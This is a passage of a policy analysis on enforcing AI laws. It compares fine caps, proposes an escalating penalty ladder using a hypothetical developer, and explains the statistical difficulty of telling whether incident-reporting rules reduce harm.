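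A request for information doesn't establish a violation, so receiving one shouldn't count towards a developer's record. But a false or misleading answer would itself violate the Act, and might be easier to prove than a failure to manage risk. A developer's first violation could therefore come from how it answered questions about an incident, as Cruise's did.

The office may struggle to check many answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. That is about one for each company that received a request. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement,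 according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### A turnover cap and a fixed cap compared

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover can gain $100 million by releasing a model without required tests, and has a 20 percent chance of paying a penalty. The expected penalty must exceed the gain to deter the developer, so the fine must be more than $500 million. The table shows the maximum fine under each rule. Its last row uses a US Senate bill from September 2026, described by Mills, that would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

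| Limit | Largest fine | Expected fine | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $300 million | Yes |
| $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 | No |
| $3 million for a repeat | $3 million | $600,000 | No |
| $250,000 a day for a year | $91 million | $18 million | No |

Under the $1 million limit, the developer would come out $99 million ahead even if the regulator caught it every time. Tripling the fine for a repeat would hardly change this. A state could try to count each release or false statement as a separate violation, but at $1 million each it would need more than 500 of them, and a court might not accept that way of counting.

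The 3 percent limit deters this developer only if the Commission is willing to impose at least a third of the maximum fine, because anything less would leave the violation profitable. The limit is too low for smaller firms with a lot to gain. At these odds, a developer with $5 billion in turnover would pay at most $150 million, or $30 million on average. The cap can deter a violation that would gain the developer $100 million only if its turnover is above about $16.7 billion. Some AI start-ups have modest sales but could raise billions from investors by releasing a model early, so the law should let regulators base the maximum on the gain when that is higher.

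Confiscating the gain is not enough by itself, because the developer would keep it four times out of five. Better detection helps more. If the regulator raised the chance of a penalty from 20 to 60 percent after a first violation, the fine needed to deter the next one would fall from $500 million to about $167 million.

### Penalties other than fines

#### Restrictions on release

Stopping a developer from releasing a product can cost it far more than a fine. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide soon after California suspended its permits, and General Motors decided in December 2024 to stop funding the robotaxi business. The suspension wasn't the only reason for GM's decision, and because the business closed, we can't tell whether it would have reoffended.

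A longer test began in 2018, when the Federal Reserve barred the American bank Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its management and controls. The bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap lasted seven years, until June 2025, which suggests that the Federal Reserve didn't lift it merely because the bank had promised to change. In 2022 another regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over its treatment of customers, but much of that misconduct predated the cap, so the order doesn't prove that the cap failed.

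For AI, a restriction should cover the kind of system involved in the violation and end when the developer passes a specific test. A ban on all releases could stop the developer from shipping security fixes.

#### Exclusion from public contracts

Governments can refuse to buy from a firm that has broken the law, but there is little evidence on whether this reduces reoffending. In November 2012 the EPA suspended BP from new federal contracts because of its conduct over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It lifted the suspension in March 2014, after BP agreed to ethics and safety terms and an outside auditor. The suspension probably gave the government leverage in negotiating those terms, but we can't tell from one case what BP would have done without it.

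The threat of exclusion from public contracts is weaker when the government depends on the firm. If only three developers can supply a model that a defence ministry needs, officials will be tempted to grant exceptions, and the developers will expect them. Exclusion would work better on deployers and smaller developers, whose public customers can easily switch. It should apply only to new contracts, so that a hospital doesn't suddenly lose a system its patients rely on.

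#### Personal liability

Lund and Sarin favour heavier penalties for guilty individuals because they doubt that politicians will allow fines large enough to deter the biggest companies. *Comment on Antitrust Sanctions* (Harrington 2010, a different Harrington from the economist who developed the inspection model) describes a similar argument about cartels by Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright, who want more penalties for individuals, especially bans from similar jobs.

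The case for personal liability rests on arguments rather than direct tests. The evidence that managers affect offending is indirect. In one early study, for example, antitrust offending fell after a change of chief executive. The usual objection is that personal liability makes employees too cautious, and it could also lead good safety engineers to avoid the jobs where they are most needed.

Prosecutors also find it hard to prove what senior people knew. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, who ran the mine's parent company, of conspiring to break safety rules, and he went to prison for a year. The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges.

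Lund and Sarin mention a bill by Senator Elizabeth Warren that would let prosecutors charge executives of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue for negligently allowing a violation. That standard would be too broad for AI while the duties are new and engineers still disagree about what careful testing involves. A better rule would make one executive sign a statement that the required tests took place, and penalise that person only for knowingly signing a false one. The penalty of losing the bonus tied to the release could apply more widely, since it doesn't require proof of intent.

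### A four-step ladder

An imaginary developer called Cedar has $50 billion in turnover and gains $100 million each time it releases an AI agent without the tests that the law requires. The regulator normally checks a fifth of releases and always notices when a release it checks is missing tests. The fines below suit a firm of this size and a violation this profitable, so lesser violations would call for smaller fines.

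| Step | Trigger | Fine | Other measures | Deadline to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first violation | 1.2% of turnover | Checks on 40% of releases | 90 days |
| 2 | A repeat, or a missed deadline at step 1 | 2% | Checks on 60% of releases; an executive certifies the tests | 60 days |
| 3 | A repeat at step 2, or proof that the firm hid serious harm | 3% | The regulator approves each release of this kind of system; no new public contracts | 30 days |
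| 4 | A breach of the step 3 restrictions | 3% | The system comes off the market; cases against managers who knowingly broke the order | 72 hours to withdraw it |

Cedar breaks the law three times:

| Violation | Chance of detection | Fine if caught | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | 20% | $600 million | $120 million |
| March 2029 | 40% | $1 billion | $400 million |
| October 2029 | 60% | $1.5 billion | $900 million |

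Cedar should expect to lose money on every violation, even the first. If it keeps breaking the rules, either its managers have misjudged the risk or they don't bear the cost themselves. A larger fine may not fix either problem, so the ladder adds certification at step 2 and control over releases at step 3.

The regulator establishes the first violation on 1 May 2028. Cedar has 30 days to propose a correction and until 30 July to complete it, which it does. The regulator establishes the second on 1 June 2029, and Cedar appeals on 20 June.

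The extra checks and the certification start at once, because waiting could put people at risk. Cedar pays the $1 billion into an account that the court controls. The court has six months to rule, so Cedar gains little by dragging out the case.

In November 2029, while the appeal is pending, the regulator establishes the third violation, which Cedar doesn't contest. Cedar moves provisionally to step 3 and needs approval for each release. The exclusion from public contracts can't take effect until the court rules, because customers who leave may not come back even if Cedar wins.

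If the court rejects the appeal in December, Cedar stays at step 3 and the exclusion begins. If Cedar wins, the March 2029 violation comes off its record, the October violation becomes its first repeat, and Cedar returns to step 2. It gets back the $1 billion with interest and pays $1 billion for the October violation instead of $1.5 billion. Under the old mine-safety rules, the March violation wouldn't have counted until the appeal ended, however long that took.

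Some triggers for higher penalties should be adjusted for firm size. Skipping a required test is a choice, so two cases can reasonably count as a repeat violation for any firm. For accidental breaches, such as filing a report a day late, the regulator should compare the firm's total with the number expected for its exposure before raising the penalty.

The European Commission could introduce much of this system of escalating penalties for general-purpose models using its existing powers over fines and access, but it would need a separate legal basis to exclude a firm from public contracts. The American states couldn't introduce a similar system with fines capped at $1 million or $3 million.

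Cedar moves down one step each time it passes four unannounced quarterly checks in a row, if it has also finished its corrections. It was on step 3 in December 2029, so it could leave the ladder in December 2032 at the earliest. Its violations would stay on file for the five-year look-back period, so a new one in 2033 would put it straight back on step 2.

Four checks separate careful firms from careless ones fairly well. If inspectors wrongly fail a compliant firm in 2 percent of checks, it has about a 92 percent chance of passing all four. A careless firm with a 50 percent chance of being caught at each check has about a 6 percent chance.

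Inspectors' mistakes also make it dangerous to have a top penalty step that firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan mention a model with a permanent group for habitual offenders. The group greatly reduces violations when inspectors are always right, but if they sometimes fail compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in it. If one wrong finding were enough to put a firm in the group, about 80 percent of fully compliant firms would be there within 20 years, assuming the same 2 percent error rate and four checks a year.

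## Testing whether the regime works

After a few years of escalating penalties, a regulator will want to know whether developers are breaking the law less or hiding it better. It can't learn this from the number of reports. Suppose AI systems cause 100 reportable incidents a year and firms report 30 of them. A new duty cuts the real number to 80 and leads firms to report 60 percent of them. Reports rise from 30 to 48, so the duty seems to have failed. If firms then report only 40 percent because they fear harsher penalties, reports fall to 32, even though there are still 80 incidents.

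*Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) cites research on North Dakota, where a policy change reduced recorded collisions with animals so much that too few remained for reliable analysis.

### Better measures than the total

| Measure | Sign of improvement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious incidents that outsiders found first | Falls | Outsiders stop looking, or firms report many trivial events |
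| Time from detection to report | Gets shorter | Firms record a later detection date |
| Corrective actions completed on time | Share rises | Firms promise only easy actions |
| Recurrence of the same cause per unit of exposure | Falls | Firms describe each cause so narrowly that nothing recurs |

Published figures on who finds incidents depend heavily on where the data come from. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents, though some of those people may have worked for the company. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) found that outsiders had discovered 95 percent of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, but a public database will contain few incidents that a firm found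 and fixed quietly. A regulator should therefore calculate its own baseline, using only serious incidents so that firms can't improve the figure with trivial reports.

To measure reporting time, the regulator should take the detection date from logs and staff messages, not from the firm's form. It also has to allow for late reports when counting incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. If a regulator counts a year's incidents on 31 December, the last few months will look safer than they were.

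A promised correction may not work. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) found some response to the problem in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. The responses ranged from restricting a feature to denying responsibility. Despite the title, they classified the responses but didn't test whether the harm came back. A regulator should count a correction as complete only when the system has passed an agreed test.

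Recurrence is the closest measure of what the regime is trying to reduce, but someone has to decide whether two incidents have the same cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm, one in which the vehicle braked unexpectedly and one in which it misidentified a stop sign. The AI Incident Database labels recurring failures "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as events with similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an earlier one. Requiring similar harms makes this definition too narrow for a regulator, because the same fault can injure a patient in one hospital and only delay treatment in another.

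### Why a real improvement can look like luck

Suppose incidents fall from 50 one year to 40 the next. This 20 percent drop is about the size of the effect that researchers found for corporate monitors. If incidents occur independently, the uncertainty in each count is roughly its square root, and the standard error of the difference is:

√(50 + 40) ≈ 9.5

The drop of 10 incidents is barely larger than one standard error, and the usual test requires nearly two. The 95 percent range runs from a fall of 29 to a rise of 9, so the regulator can't rule out that nothing changed.

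Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that really exists. With 50 incidents in the first year, the power to detect a true 20 percent fall is only about 18 percent. To reach the conventional 80 percent, the expected drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That number is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84, which provides the 80 percent power. Writing N for the number of incidents in the earlier period:

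0.2N = 2.8 × √(N + 0.8N), which gives N ≈ 350

| True fall in incidents | Incidents needed in the earlier period |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,490 |
| 20% | About 350 |
| 30% | About 150 |
| 50% | About 47 |

A regulator with 50 incidents a year could therefore detect a halving but would probably miss a much smaller drop. The AI Incident Database's worldwide total of 362 incidents for 2025 would barely be enough to detect a 20 percent drop, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives a 2023 total of only 149. One country's regulator would see only some of these incidents, and a single developer's record would be smaller still.

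The calculation assumes that the two periods are equally long, that people use AI equally often in both, and that firms report the same share of incidents. It also assumes that incidents are independent, which is often badly wrong for AI. If every fault causes five incidents, the fall from 50 to 40 incidents is a fall from ten faults to eight. The standard error then rises from 9.5 to about 21, and the regulator would need nearly 1,800 incidents to detect a 20 percent fall.

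*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, found real harm in 81 of 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted, or 24 percent. Treating the records as independent gave a range of 20 to 29 percent. Grouping them by source website widened the range to 15 to 38 percent, about as wide as expected from a sixth as many independent records.

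Clustering by firm has a similar effect, because one company's new model or policy can affect all of its later incidents at once. In Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues' *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), five companies accounted for 76 percent of 1,901 incidents. A fall in that total might mean only that one of the five had withdrawn a bad product.

Having few developers also makes experiments difficult. Suppose a regulator randomly applies a new rule to three of six developers, and all three improve more than any of the others. Chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, so even a perfect result would only just meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Developers also replace their models so often that a fall in incidents may be due to a better model rather than the rule.

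It is even harder to test whether a law reduces the risk of rare disasters. If a catastrophe occurs once every five years on average, the chance of five years without one is 37 percent. If a law halves the risk, that chance rises to only 61 percent, so five years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the law worked.

### What studies in 2026 found

Abraham and colleagues tested whether a public database can replace compulsory reports by comparing self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When the researchers sorted each month into phases, such as rapid expansion, the phases in the two sources matched barely more often than they would by chance.

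The mismatch may be partly due to coverage, since the database included some crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Still, a regulator relying on the database would have missed several changes that appeared in the official reports. The database's incident count was flat from late 2020 to late 2024. Incidents per million miles seemed to fall, but that decline could easily have been chance (p = 0.27).

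*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating exposure and harm per unit of exposure separately. In this framework, a problem is "escalating" if both are rising and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit of exposure is falling. The case study covered conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But some of the 2025 entries described many conversations, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose more than five-thousandfold, from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025.

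Mengesha and colleagues would give no estimate if experts' plausible range spanned more than a factor of 100. Regulators should adopt a similar rule, because a precise-looking trend based on such uncertain estimates could do more harm than admitting that the trend is unknown.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether official disclosure captures incidents by comparing 9,001 incidents from three databases with the financial filings of 328 SEC-registered companies. For the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after, they used AI models to classify the type of risk, and people checked samples. In half of these cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7 percent.

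The low figure shows that financial filings are a poor substitute for incident reports, but not that these companies broke the law, since they only had to disclose risks that would matter to investors. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. They also omit private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

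Mumtaz and colleagues searched reports of their 480 incidents for signs that firms had met nine provisions in three AI and data protection frameworks. They found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9 percent of the cases to which they applied Article 73 of the EU AI Act. That figure doesn't measure lawbreaking, because the Act's high-risk duties hadn't taken effect and a confidential report wouldn't appear in the news. The researchers also report that firms at least partly met the Act's monitoring duty in 87.5 percent of the incidents the firms had detected themselves and 5.3 percent of the others. But they counted how an incident was detected as one sign of monitoring, so some of that gap comes from their method.

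Individual cases test the reporting laws more directly. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. OpenAI notified the EU about that breach but filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", as the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about RubyGems anyway. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators, and concludes that the reporting regimes have important gaps.

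### Designs that could still teach something

#### Random audits

Auditors could examine firms' logs from randomly chosen days and check whether the firms had reported the incidents found there. Suppose auditors find 40 reportable incidents and firms had reported 24 of them, or 60 percent. If firms filed 48 reports that year, the best estimate of the true number of incidents is 80. But because the audit is so small, the real reporting rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 75 percent, which would mean between 64 and 107 incidents. Auditors could narrow the range by sampling risky uses more heavily and adjusting for this in the calculation.

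#### Phased introduction among deployers

There are enough deployers for a randomized experiment. A regulator could put 200 randomly chosen hospitals under a new reporting duty in January 2028 and make another 200 wait a year. A model update in March would affect both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison. The regulator would need to audit the waiting hospitals too, because their own reports wouldn't be comparable with those filed under the duty.

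The main weakness is that a report from one hospital may lead the developer to fix the model everywhere. The waiting hospitals would then improve too, and the experiment would understate the benefit. Assigning whole regions instead of individual hospitals wouldn't help if the regions used the same model, so the regulator should record which corrections reached both groups.

#### Comparing jurisdictions

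Rules vary between countries, so researchers could compare countries that have a reporting duty with countries that don't. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents across their twenty jurisdictions, and 78 places where they looked for a rule and confirmed there was none. The comparison would need an outcome that both countries record in the same way, such as injuries in hospital records, because a country with a reporting duty will naturally have more reports.

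Developers also tend to sell the same models everywhere, so one country's rule can make another country safer. The rules keep changing too. In November 2026, less than a year after its reporting duty began, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Comparing deployers on either side of a border is probably more useful than comparing totals for the same few developers.

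#### Matching company reports with independent databases

If two lists of incidents are independent, a regulator can use their overlap to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose firms report 60 incidents, a public database has 40, and 20 appear in both. The database contains a third of the incidents that firms reported, so it probably contains about a third of all incidents. The estimated total is therefore 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120. The two lists together contain 80, so both missed about 40.

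The estimate is too low if journalists learn about incidents from company reports, or if dramatic incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. With an overlap of 30, the same formula would give only 80. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines official aviation records, gives no such estimate because the lists it would compare are already among its sources. An AI regulator that plans to check its own records against another database should keep the two separate.

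#### Detailed case reviews

For the rarest and worst incidents, case reviews may be the only useful method. They can show how a measure works or fails, but not how often. Reviewers would check whether a rule changed a decision, for example whether an executive delayed a release because the tests she had to certify weren't finished. They should also examine some randomly chosen releases that went well, because otherwise every safeguard they study will seem to have failed.

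### What to fix in advance

A regulator that chooses its measure after seeing the data can nearly always find one that improved. Before a new rule starts, it should publish:

- The main measure, the unit of exposure, and how it will count several injuries from one fault.
- The baseline period. For the AI Office's new enforcement powers, comparing the months since August 2026 with July alone would be misleading, because the Hugging Face breach made July unusually bad.
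- How long it will wait for late reports before counting a year's incidents.
- The smallest improvement that would justify the cost, and how many incidents it needs to detect it.
- Who will do the analysis. This should be someone outside the enforcement team, with the data open to other researchers where privacy allows.
- What it will do after each possible result.

The main measure in the hospital experiment could be the share of faults corrected within 30 days, as found by audits of both groups. Suppose the regulator decides that the duty is worth its cost only if it raises this share by at least 10 percentage points. If auditors find 200 independent faults in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 10 points either way.

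| Estimated gain | 95% range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 7 to 27 | Extend the duty to all hospitals |
| 4 points | −6 to 14 | Continue for one more year with larger audits |
| −2 points | −12 to 8 | Change the duty or drop it, because even the best plausible gain is too small |

If the second year is also inconclusive, the regulator could keep cheap measures and end expensive ones, such as full-time monitors. It should also commit in advance to withdrawing a penalty increase if audits show that the share of incidents firms report has since dropped by more than 10 percentage points, and the drop is too large to be due to chance. This should apply even if the number of reported incidents has fallen.
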